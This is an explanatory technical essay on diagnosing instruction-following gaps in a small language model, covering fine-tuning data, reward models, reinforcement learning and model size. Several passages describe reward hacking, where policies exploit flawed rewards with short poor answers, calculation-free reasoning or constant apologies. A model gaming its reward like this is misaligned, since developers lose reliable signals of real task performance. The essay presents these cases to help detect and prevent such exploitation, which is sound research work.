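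*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about how much data instruction tuning needs. The best-known case for a small dataset is LIMA (2023), whose 1,030 carefully chosen examples produced strong results. One explanation is that the base model has already learned how to respond during pretraining, and fine-tuning only makes it do so reliably.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues took the idea further by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. A judge model compared it with a Llama 2 trained on the full examples. The model trained without instructions won 43% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model won 2.4% of its comparisons with the model trained on the full examples.

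Adjusting the base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules gave a win rate of 24.4% without any training. The rules made the model more likely to stop as a response got longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Much of what looks like learning to follow instructions may therefore be learning to write in the form of an answer.

This test doesn't show how much data a model needs to follow a word limit, because no training example connects "at most 30 words" with a 30-word response once the instructions are deleted. The judge also compared overall quality on ordinary requests, so a model could do well and still fail to meet most exact requirements.

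A much larger experiment gave LIMA less support. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models. They took 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks, two of which scored responses to open-ended instructions. LIMA gave no substantial gain over Alpaca and UltraChat, two less carefully assembled general instruction sets. But the results did support the claim that a small dataset is often enough. On three base models, training on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over training on 1,000.

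Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, reported that training on less data could even give better results. They ranked Alpaca's 52,002 examples by how poorly a model handled each one when shown a similar example first. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on the top 520 averaged 56.2% on four benchmarks, against 55.3% with the full set, and training on the top 5% to 15% gave still higher scores. Because the ranking changed which examples the model saw as well as how many, the result doesn't show that 520 random examples would work as well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared ranked examples with random ones, using a different ranking method, and found that training on the top quarter scored only half a point more than training on a random quarter.

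These results are weak evidence about small models. The studies by Harada, Jiang, Hewitt and their colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters or more, and a smaller base model may have less ability for a few examples to bring out. The 4-billion-parameter model tested by Kopiczko and colleagues did well on a few thousand examples, but it memorised them sooner than an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. It did best after 8 passes through the examples, while the larger model did best after 16. Their tests also covered mathematics and science, not exact requirements such as word limits, so the published results don't give the developer enough reason to skip the nested subsets.

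### Repairing the responses

Some poor responses can be found without training a model. The program that scores the test can also score the 20,000 training responses against the requirements in their prompts. If many of the requests for a 30-word summary have 70-word responses, the model is learning to ignore the limit.

The experiment changes only the responses and keeps the prompts, the number of examples and the number of steps fixed. The developer repairs only the responses that fail the check, because a model that rewrites all 20,000 will also change the style and length of the good ones. The developer then trains again with several seeds and compares the pass rates. Longer responses contain more training tokens, so the developer should report the total number of tokens before and after the repair.

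Kopiczko and colleagues ran a version of this experiment. They had two teacher models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, write solutions to problems from the same collection, then trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on each set for up to 32 passes. With 6,400 updates, the best average scores were 21.6% for the small teacher's solutions and 26.1% for the large teacher's. With 25,600 updates and larger subsets, the best score fell slightly to 20.8% for the small teacher but rose to 35.5% for the large one. A flat curve in the nested-subset test can therefore mean that the responses are too poor for adding more to help. But better teachers don't always help, because a small model may be unable to imitate a very strong one.

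The same researchers also show why the prompts have to stay the same. They split the large teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and training on the wrong ones worked about as well as training on the right ones. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on graduate-level science questions, and the model trained on correct ones scored 23.4%. The wrong answers probably came from harder problems, which may have taught the model more, so the experiment can't separate the effect of correct answers from the effect of hard questions.

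*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* makes the strongest recent claim for repairing data. Yang, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score about 300,000 public examples, then merge low-scoring ones into new examples. In the full method, the model followed a set of merging strategies, checked each result and revised those that failed. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks.

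| Training data | Examples | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring, unchanged | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Low-scoring, random selection | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Low-scoring, rewritten one by one | 54,888 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Low-scoring, merged without the rules | 54,888 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Low-scoring, merged with rules and checks | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 |

For Mistral, the rules and checks added 6.6 points over plain merging. The amount of data mattered less. Training on 20% of the final examples gave an average of 51.2, and training on all of them gave 52.9. The 1.7-point difference is about one standard error, based on only two seeds. These averages leave out one of the five benchmarks, a test of truthfulness, so they can't be compared directly with the 45.6 and 52.2.

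The 6.6-point gain cannot all be credited to better responses, because merging also creates new prompts and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, may have changed the mix of tasks. The row for examples rewritten one by one is the closest match to the developer's experiment. Those examples did worse than a random selection of unchanged ones, although both figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the final examples and judged only 18 of the answers faithful and consistent, so even the best-performing data contained many flaws.

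None of the five benchmarks tests requirements such as word limits. Yang and colleagues also removed examples that depended on an exact format, such as tables and code, before merging. Their method therefore offers little help with the invented model's broken JSON.

Harada and colleagues suggest that developers can also measure a dataset's perplexity for the base model before training. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token, so a low value means that the model predicts the text well. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted those gains better than similarity to the test questions did. This is a correlation across datasets that differ in many other ways. It is still worth computing the perplexity of the repaired responses, because a repair that makes them much harder for a small model to predict may lose some of its benefit.

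### Leaving out one type of instruction

To test coverage, the developer replaces every example of one type, such as those that set a word limit, with the same number of other examples, then trains a new model for the same number of steps. The developer compares this model with the original on prompts of the missing type.

| Pass rate with the type in training | Pass rate without it | Likely meaning |
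|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model needs examples of this type, so other missing types probably matter too |
| High | High | The ability carries over from other examples or from pretraining |
| Low | Low | The examples don't teach the requirement, because they are too few or too poor or the model can't learn it |
| Low | High | The examples do harm, perhaps because their responses break the limit |

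"High" and "low" are relative to how often the model meets the requirement by accident. The replacements also must not restate the requirement in different words, such as "keep it under two lines".

The test needs more prompts of the chosen type than a general benchmark usually has. If 60 of the 500 test prompts contain a word limit, a pass rate of 40% on them has a standard error of 6.3 points. Writing 300 more of these prompts would reduce the standard error to 2.6 points.

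If the first row applies, the developer can look for instruction types missing from the training data and add a few hundred examples of each, again replacing other examples to keep the total at 20,000. An improvement on only those types would support the coverage explanation. If the model improves on all types, the new examples may have better responses than the ones they replaced.

Existing evidence suggests that a general ability to answer requests carries over to new types of instruction more easily than the ability to meet exact requirements. A model that Hewitt and colleagues trained only to write poems could also produce recipes and biographies on request. It won 23.7% of comparisons with the normally trained model, far more than the base model did but well short of the 50% that would indicate equality. The open model mentioned earlier, however, did far worse on IFBench's new types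 of exact requirement than on IFEval's familiar ones.

In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) measured a dataset's coverage by placing its instructions on a map according to meaning, dividing the map into 250,000 cells and counting the occupied ones. They then built 36 training sets of 20,000 examples that differed in coverage and in "depth", an estimate of how much the model could learn from each example. Together, the two measures explained over 70% of the variation in held-out loss. But a request for a summary and a request for a 30-word summary may fall in the same cell, so a dataset could cover the map well and still contain no word limits. For this developer, a simple count of examples by type of requirement is more useful.

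Adding one type of data can also make a model worse at following other instructions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had about 59,000 examples in which the model reasons before answering, and to preserve direct answering they included about as many in which it answers directly. Training on both kinds in one pass made the model skip its reasoning on 23.6% of the questions where they had asked for it. Training on the reasoning examples first and then on the mixture reduced this to at most 1.3%, but the models then left out the requested final line in 33% to 40% of responses. Models trained only on reasoning examples left it out in 2% to 12%, although changing the random seed could raise that to 41%.

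Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 separately trained models. The six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, and the nine then trained on the mixture averaged 66.7%. A difference that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand random regroupings of the 15 scores (p = 0.0008). However, the models also came from different versions of the dataset. When they regrouped scores only within each version, just 16 arrangements were possible and the p-value rose to 0.125. They ran the comparison on a Qwen model much larger than the invented one, and in single runs on an OpenAI model the difference was reversed.

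The order of the data or the extra training steps may have contributed to the missing final lines, along with the direct-answer examples. The models that went on to the mixture also had more training, and the single-pass models saw the same kinds of data but left out the final line only 12% of the time. In a later test, models that had never trained on the direct-answer examples showed no detectable loss of direct answering, so those examples may not have been needed. A developer who adds data to fill a gap should keep the number of steps fixed, mix the new examples with the old ones, and check the pass rate on every other type of requirement.

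## Testing the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage

Neither the length of fine-tuning nor the number of examples explains most of the invented model's 15-point gap, so the developer next examines reinforcement learning. This stage can fail to teach a requirement, or it can undo what SFT taught.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

The first test needs only a copy of the weights from the end of SFT. The developer samples 16 responses to each prompt from this checkpoint and from the final model, using the same prompts, format and decoding settings, then compares the two models' pass rate, pass@16, average reward and average response length.

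If the pass rate has risen and pass@16 hasn't, reinforcement learning has made the model more likely to write compliant responses that the SFT model could already produce. If the pass rate has fallen and pass@16 has held steady, the model can still comply but does so less often, and the simplest remedy is to go back to the SFT checkpoint. A fall in both suggests too many updates or too weak a penalty. If the average reward has risen but the pass rate hasn't, the reward model is probably rewarding something other than the stated requirements. If the average reward hasn't changed either, the policy has barely changed.

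Both checkpoints come from one training run. To see whether another seed gives the same result, the developer can repeat only the reinforcement learning stage from the same SFT checkpoint.

### Replacing the reward model with an exact checker

If reinforcement learning harmed the model or barely helped, the developer can repeat it with the reward model replaced by a program that checks the requirements. The program gives a response 1 if it meets every stated requirement and 0 otherwise. Both runs start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts and number of updates. If the model trained with the program ends with a clearly higher pass rate, the reward model was limiting the other model's performance. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point difference takes at least two runs with each reward.

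*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses one model both to write responses and to score them against a checklist. A reference run on the same training data replaces those scores with an exact IFEval-style checker. This removes errors in both the checklists and the scoring, so the run indicates how much better the learned reward could be.

The two rewards have to be on the same scale. Reinforcement learning usually maximises

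average reward − λ × KL,

where KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on this balance as dividing λ by 10, so a reward model with scores from −10 to 10 would train under a much weaker penalty than a checker with scores of 0 and 1. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, dealt with this by sampling 10 responses to each of 500 prompts. They then subtracted each reward model's mean score and divided by its standard deviation.

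Similar pass rates in the two runs don't rule out a problem with the reward model, because the checker provides no training signal on a prompt where every response fails. If many training prompts are as hard as the 190 test prompts that the invented model never passed, the checker will often score every response to a prompt 0. When the reward stays at zero, Verma recommends first checking how much rewards vary among responses to the same prompt, then checking the answer-extraction program and the format reward. A cap on response length can also cause zero rewards. In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a cap of 1,024 tokens cut off about 90% of training responses, leaving almost none that could earn the reward for a correct answer. They raised the cap to 1,536 tokens.

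A checker can also reward bad responses, as it did for the small Qwen3 model that learned to write short, poor answers. To prevent this, Yoon and colleagues set a range of likelihood for each prompt. A response below the range keeps the checker's reward, and one inside it gets a bonus if that reward was positive. A response above the range gets zero. Kirouane and Petrocheilos took the simpler precaution of writing 28 attacks on their reward before training. These exposed three ways to cheat the draft reward, including fluent reasoning that earned full marks without any calculation. The developer could similarly test its checker on a bare list of keywords or an empty JSON object.

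### The same test without training

The developer can get much of this information from the 16 responses it already has for each prompt. It scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one for each prompt, a method called best-of-N sampling. It then compares three pass rates.

| How the response is chosen | Invented pass rate |
|---|---|
| At random (the average response) | 38% |
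| By the reward model | 45% |
| By the exact checker | 62% |

The checker's 62% is the model's pass@16 and sets the ceiling. The share of the possible gain that the reward model recovers is

(45 − 38)/(62 − 38) = 7/24, or 29%.

A reward model that recovers 0% does no better than choosing at random, and a negative figure means that it tends to score failing responses higher than compliant ones. In the invented example, the reward model chose a failing response on 85 prompts when a compliant one was available. The developer can calculate the standard error of the 7-point gain from the differences on individual prompts. If it is about 2 points, the true share recovered could be anywhere from about 13% to 45%, not exactly 29%.

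The developer can then look for a pattern in the 85 misses. If the reward model's choices are longer than the average response, a preference for length may explain the 74-word summary. If the reward model picks well on JSON and badly on word limits, it may need more training pairs that differ only in whether they keep to the limit. It may also be choosing better-written responses that break a requirement, so a low share doesn't mean it is bad at everything.

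These 16 responses come from the final model, which has already trained against this reward model. The developer should repeat the test on responses from the SFT checkpoint, because those are closer to what the reward model scored when reinforcement learning began.

### Why good choices don't guarantee good training

Best-of-16 can only select from responses that the policy already writes fairly often, but training can make a rare response common, even one that the reward wrongly favors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this danger with three possible outputs and a reward that is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The starting probabilities below are invented.

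| Output | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 1% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third output is the least acceptable but has the highest reward. It appears in only 15% of groups of 16 samples, and in the other groups the reward model almost always picks the first output. Best-of-16 therefore raises average acceptability from 0.75 to 0.83, which makes the reward model look sound.

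In training with a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/λ).

With λ at 0.1, the average acceptability is again 0.83. With λ at 0.002, the third output receives more than 99% of the probability and the average falls to 0.40. Both cases use the same reward model, but the weaker penalty lets training exploit the reward model's mistake.

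Best-of-N also depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. Training depends on how far apart the scores are as well.

### Accuracy and variance of the reward

Razin and colleagues distinguish a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance is the average squared distance of the model's scores from their mean, over responses that the current policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

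Suppose four responses run from worst to best. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54, so its accuracy is perfect but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125. Another scores them 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, which puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order but gives a variance of 0.082. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest. With the first reward model, every score is close to the average, so the updates barely favor any response over another.

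Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training. In the example, the first model's variance is about 655 times smaller, so the minimum time is about 8.7 times longer, other things being equal. The result gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. The minimum also depends on the size of the gain, the penalty, the maximum response length and the network.

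The proof assumes infinitely small updates and exact gradients, whereas real training takes finite steps and estimates gradients from a few samples. Razin and colleagues also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can increase the true reward arbitrarily slowly, even when training with a very inaccurate one increases it quickly, and that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. Those two results assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

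Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold but doesn't solve the problem, because it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradients. Low variance matters when it remains after the scores are put on a common scale. This happens when a reward model gives some prompts much higher scores than others but hardly distinguishes between responses to the same prompt.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using a strong reward model as the "true" reward. One reward model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111. It improved the true reward more slowly than models with variances of 0.314 to 0.630 that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The researchers had created the perfectly accurate model artificially, by shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half of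 the prompts, so the experiment shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. For the first few epochs, training on some of the less accurate models even increased the true reward more than training on the true reward did. In a short run, training on the developer's checker could likewise improve compliance less than training on a reward model, even if the checker judges compliance at least as accurately.

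The evidence for variance as a predictor is weaker for smaller policies. For the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.89. When that policy was trained with SFT on the reward models' training data, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.29, apparently because the reward models then had similar variances. Each correlation was calculated from only a handful of reward models.

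Razin and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter policies with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward, in normalised units.

| Reward model | Score on an accuracy benchmark | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B after SFT | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
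| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model did best for each policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three and raised its own reward the most, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise as much. The rankings can also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With a different one, the four reward models gave almost identical results for the Llama policy in the middle column.

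The developer can calculate both properties from its existing samples. The variance comes from the 16 scores for each prompt. For accuracy, the developer pairs every passing response with every failing response to the same prompt and counts how often the passing one scores higher. The 190 prompts with no passing response contribute no pairs, so this accuracy covers only the easier prompts.

### What a benchmark score predicts

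Developers often choose a public reward model by its score on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well such a score predicts results. In five of the benchmark's six parts, the reward model has to identify the one good response among four. One part covers exact requirements like those in IFBench, and all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, which helps keep their general quality similar. Of the 21 leading reward models in the published ranking, 14 picked the compliant response less than half the time; random guessing would pick it a quarter of the time. A reward model that is strong in general can therefore still be bad at checking requirements such as word limits.

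Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tests. The correlation was lower for IFEval, which also correlated less with the other tests. The team chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones produced too many correct answers for the reward models to make a difference. A small model can instead produce no good response to choose.

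They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, decent score | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same origin, poor score | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
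| Built on a different post-trained model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same origin, but trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within each column. The three reward models built on a different post-trained model had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best choices among 16 responses, but training with them barely improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty didn't remove the gap. The nine well-matched models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them performed about equally well. Malik and colleagues took the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline and may partly explain this similarity.

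Their results may not transfer directly to a 1-billion-parameter policy. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have levelled off near 60 because it had reached its own limit, and a smaller one could level off at a different point or need a better reward model to find rare compliant responses. The warning about origins probably still applies, because developers of small models often use a larger reward model from another family. Razin and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. In their main runs, a Llama-based reward model did best for all four Llama policies of 1 and 3 billion parameters, but some margins were tiny. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. For the invented developer, this would mean training a reward model from its own SFT checkpoint, on responses to its own prompts.

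The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar reversal in work on reward models that give their verdicts by generating text. Models that reasoned before answering did better on validation tests than those that answered directly, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when the models were used to train a policy.

### Recognising over-optimisation

Even a fairly good reward model can do harm if training continues for too long. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. In the classic 2022 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance as measured by a stronger reward model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

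The developer can detect this by measuring the average reward and the pass rate at regular checkpoints during reinforcement learning. If the pass rate starts to fall while the reward keeps climbing, training has gone too far. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises checking each component of the reward separately and then auditing the model's behaviour. Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided in advance to stop any run in which the reward rose together with the share of missing final lines.

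Reading the highest-scoring responses often reveals the cause. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained with such a reward model could learn to apologise in every answer, which would use up words in a 30-word summary.

The pass rate doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work on choosing among sampled responses, in which the true reward could improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. If a reward model scores every response exactly 2 points too high, its errors are large but harmless, because the ranking doesn't change. Errors do damage when they favour a particular kind of bad response. The developer can look for early signs of this in the 16 samples by taking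 the response the reward model scores highest from groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. If these top-scoring responses pass less often in groups of 16 than in groups of 4, the reward model is giving its highest scores to responses that fail.

The risk remains without a separate reward model. The survey on reward hacking reports similar declines for direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

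If the pass rate on the development prompts peaked early, the developer can use the checkpoint from the peak, and a stronger penalty may also help. If the pass rate fell from the first checkpoints, stopping earlier won't help much, and the reward is a more likely cause.

### Training with random rewards

An improvement after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward caused it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite earlier work in which random rewards recovered most of the gain on models from the family they used. Training may only bring out behavior the model already had.

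They therefore included a control in which each reward was a random number. All the runs started from one fine-tuned Qwen model and used the same 2,000 prompts, seed and data order, with 8 responses per prompt. Programs calculated the rewards in the other runs, so no reward model was involved.

| Run | Missing final line | Answer leaked into the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.1% | 3.53% | 73.7% |
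| Random reward | 22.1% | 3.61% | 74.0% |
| Correct answer, requested format and finishing in time | 2.5% | 0.00% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus reasoning in the right language | 5.6% | 0.04% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus obeying requests to switch language | 2.8% | 0.02% | 77.0% |

The control used the same prompts, number of updates and scoring program as the other three runs, so none of these can explain why responses without a final line almost disappeared in those runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't claim the accuracy gain of about 3 points as a result, because it is smaller than the spread they had measured between seeds.

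Each run used a single seed, but the three real-reward runs agreed closely, so luck is unlikely to explain the missing lines. Random rewards push the weights in no consistent direction, so the random-reward control probably stayed closer to its starting point than the other runs did. It therefore can't rule out that some other consistent reward, such as one for finishing quickly, would have had much the same effect. All three real rewards included both the requested format and finishing in time, so separating the two would require another run that rewards only one of them.

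The same control can help explain a drop in pass rate. If the invented model's pass rate falls as much with random rewards as with the reward model, the updates themselves are causing the drop, and the developer should check the learning rate and the penalty first. If it falls only with the reward model, the developer should look at which responses that model scores highly.

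## Testing model size

No single test of the training budget, the data or the reward model has explained the invented model's 15-point gap. The model may be too small, but these results alone don't show that it is.

### Why elimination is weak evidence

Developers often consider model size last, because testing it requires another base model and a new round of training. If earlier tests found no other cause, that supports blaming size only if those tests would have detected the real cause. Blaming size can sound reasonable even when they wouldn't have, because larger models usually score better.

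Suppose that exactly one of the seven causes listed at the start is responsible, and that all seven are equally likely. Each of the six causes other than size has a test with an 80% chance of exposing it, and no test gives a false alarm. If all six tests find nothing, the probability that size is responsible is

1 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.2) = 45%.

If each test had only a 50% chance of exposing its cause, the probability would be 25%. If there were an eighth, equally likely cause that nobody had thought to test, the original 45% would fall to 31%.

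The hypothetical developer has even less reason to blame model size, because some of the tests did find an effect. Several causes may each account for a few points. A fault that all the runs share, such as a lack of JSON examples, can also keep every score low and be mistaken for a limit on what the model can learn.

### What would count as evidence

A convincing case for size requires the same recipe to score better at each larger size, across at least three sizes. With only two, one unusually good or bad base model could produce the whole difference, as Thomas's near-identical twins showed. The developer should also retune the learning rate at each size, trying the same number of rates each time so that no model has more chances of a lucky score.

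The third result is that the small model's pass rate has leveled off with both more data and more training steps. If it is still rising as the developer adds data, the larger model may only be learning faster from the same examples, and more examples might let the small one catch up. In the invented example, the small model's pass rate has nearly leveled off with more steps but is still rising with more data.

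There are three ways to compare sizes, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Design | Compute for each training run | What can differ besides size |
|---|---|---|
| Test released models of one family | None | Pretraining, instruction data, distillation and reinforcement learning |
| Apply the recipe to a smaller base model | About half, for a model half the size | Pretraining, and how well the recipe suits each size |
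| Apply the recipe to several base models, including larger ones | About three times as much at 3 billion parameters | The same as for a smaller base model |

### The Qwen3.5 comparison

Farajidizaji and Raina's July 2026 study is the most detailed recent comparison of released models. They tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, pairing each ordinary instruction with a contrary one, such as one to pick a wrong answer. They used three datasets each for multiple-choice questions, sentiment and arithmetic. They wrote three versions of each instruction, used greedy decoding and turned off the models' thinking mode.

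The table shows the conditional failure rate (how often a model repeated the ordinary answer on items it could solve) as a percentage averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
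| Short informal texts | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Film reviews | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The largest model did far better than the smallest on all nine datasets, but the failure rate fell with every increase in size on only one, the short informal texts. On all three multiple-choice datasets, it was higher at 2 billion parameters than at 0.8 billion, and on MultiArith it was more than three times as high at 27 billion as at 9 billion. There is no single size at which these models start to follow contrary instructions. The largest drop in failure rate came between 4 and 9 billion parameters on the reading questions, and between 2 and 4 billion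 on the science questions.

The MultiArith reversal is hard to interpret. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% of the 180 problems under the ordinary instruction and the 9-billion-parameter model solved 78%, so their failure rates are based on different sets of problems. A fairer comparison would use only the problems both models solved. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 problems, too few for a reliable failure rate.

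Some of the failures at middle sizes can't come from a simple lack of capacity. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With only three values, the best and worst wordings must have differed by more than 80 points. A model that can give the opposite sentiment under one wording has enough parameters for the task, so its failure under another wording probably has more to do with what its training covered.

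A low failure rate doesn't always show that a model is following the instruction either. A model that ignored both instructions and picked one of four options at random would repeat the right answer 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on the reading questions. The 9-billion-parameter model probably wasn't guessing, since it answered 93% of the same questions correctly under the ordinary instruction, but the average alone doesn't rule out guessing. The 27-billion-parameter model's rates on multiple-choice questions are well below 25%, which is clear evidence that it followed the instruction.

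The way the models had to answer may have exaggerated the effect of size. For multiple-choice and sentiment items, Farajidizaji and Raina scored only the first token, and for arithmetic they told the models to give the final answer without explanation. A model had to find the ordinary answer and then change it without writing out any steps. Larger networks do more computation for each token, so this format may favor them. Repeating the test with thinking turned on would show how much of the gap between small and large models remains.

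The software also differed between sizes. For the sentiment and arithmetic tasks, they ran the smaller models on rented processors but used an outside service for the two largest, without controlling the numerical precision. They ran every model through that service for the multiple-choice questions, so this problem doesn't affect those results.

### Whether the smaller models had the same training

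Farajidizaji and Raina attribute the differences to scale because, they write, the models share an architecture and post-training recipe and differ mainly in parameter count. If Qwen trained the smaller models differently, the comparison measures the effects of both training and size.

In the previous generation, Qwen trained its smaller models by distillation instead of the four-stage method it used for the flagships. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which the small models learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. Distillation took a tenth of the processor time of the four-stage method and gave better results, both on a single attempt and over 64 attempts.

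The published evidence doesn't settle the question for Qwen3.5. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the launch post from February 2026, describes the 397-billion-parameter flagship and doesn't mention distillation. It says that the reinforcement learning software supports models of all sizes, but the software can run very different training recipes. It says a technical report will follow, which may give more detail.

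Qwen seems to have prepared the models for different uses. The 2-billion-parameter model answers directly by default, according to its model card, while the 4-billion-parameter model generates reasoning first. Qwen recommends the 0.8-billion-parameter model for prototyping, research and fine-tuning on specific tasks, "in light of its parameter scale". This is a reason not to assume that the post-training recipes were the same, though it doesn't show that they differed.

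Distillation could bias the comparison in either direction. If it works as well as Qwen reported for the previous generation, the small Qwen3.5 models are better than the flagship recipe would have made them, so the table understates the effect of size. But the table overstates it if the larger models practised unusual instructions during reinforcement learning and the small ones didn't. The larger released models are much better at following contrary instructions, but these results don't show how much of that advantage comes from their size.

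### Small models that match larger ones

Comparing models across generations leads to a different conclusion about what small models can do. The table combines Qwen's published results for its 4- and 9-billion-parameter models with Alibaba Cloud's published results for the flagship. IFEval and IFBench are the tests of exact requirements described earlier.

| Model | Total parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
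|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5 flagship | 397 billion | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, July 2025 version | 30 billion | 88.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 88.9 | 69.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the older Qwen model on both tests, with less than a seventh of the parameters. However, the older model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two need a similar amount of computation per token. On IFBench, the new model also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from Anthropic for which Alibaba Cloud reports a score of 58.0, but lower than both OpenAI models.

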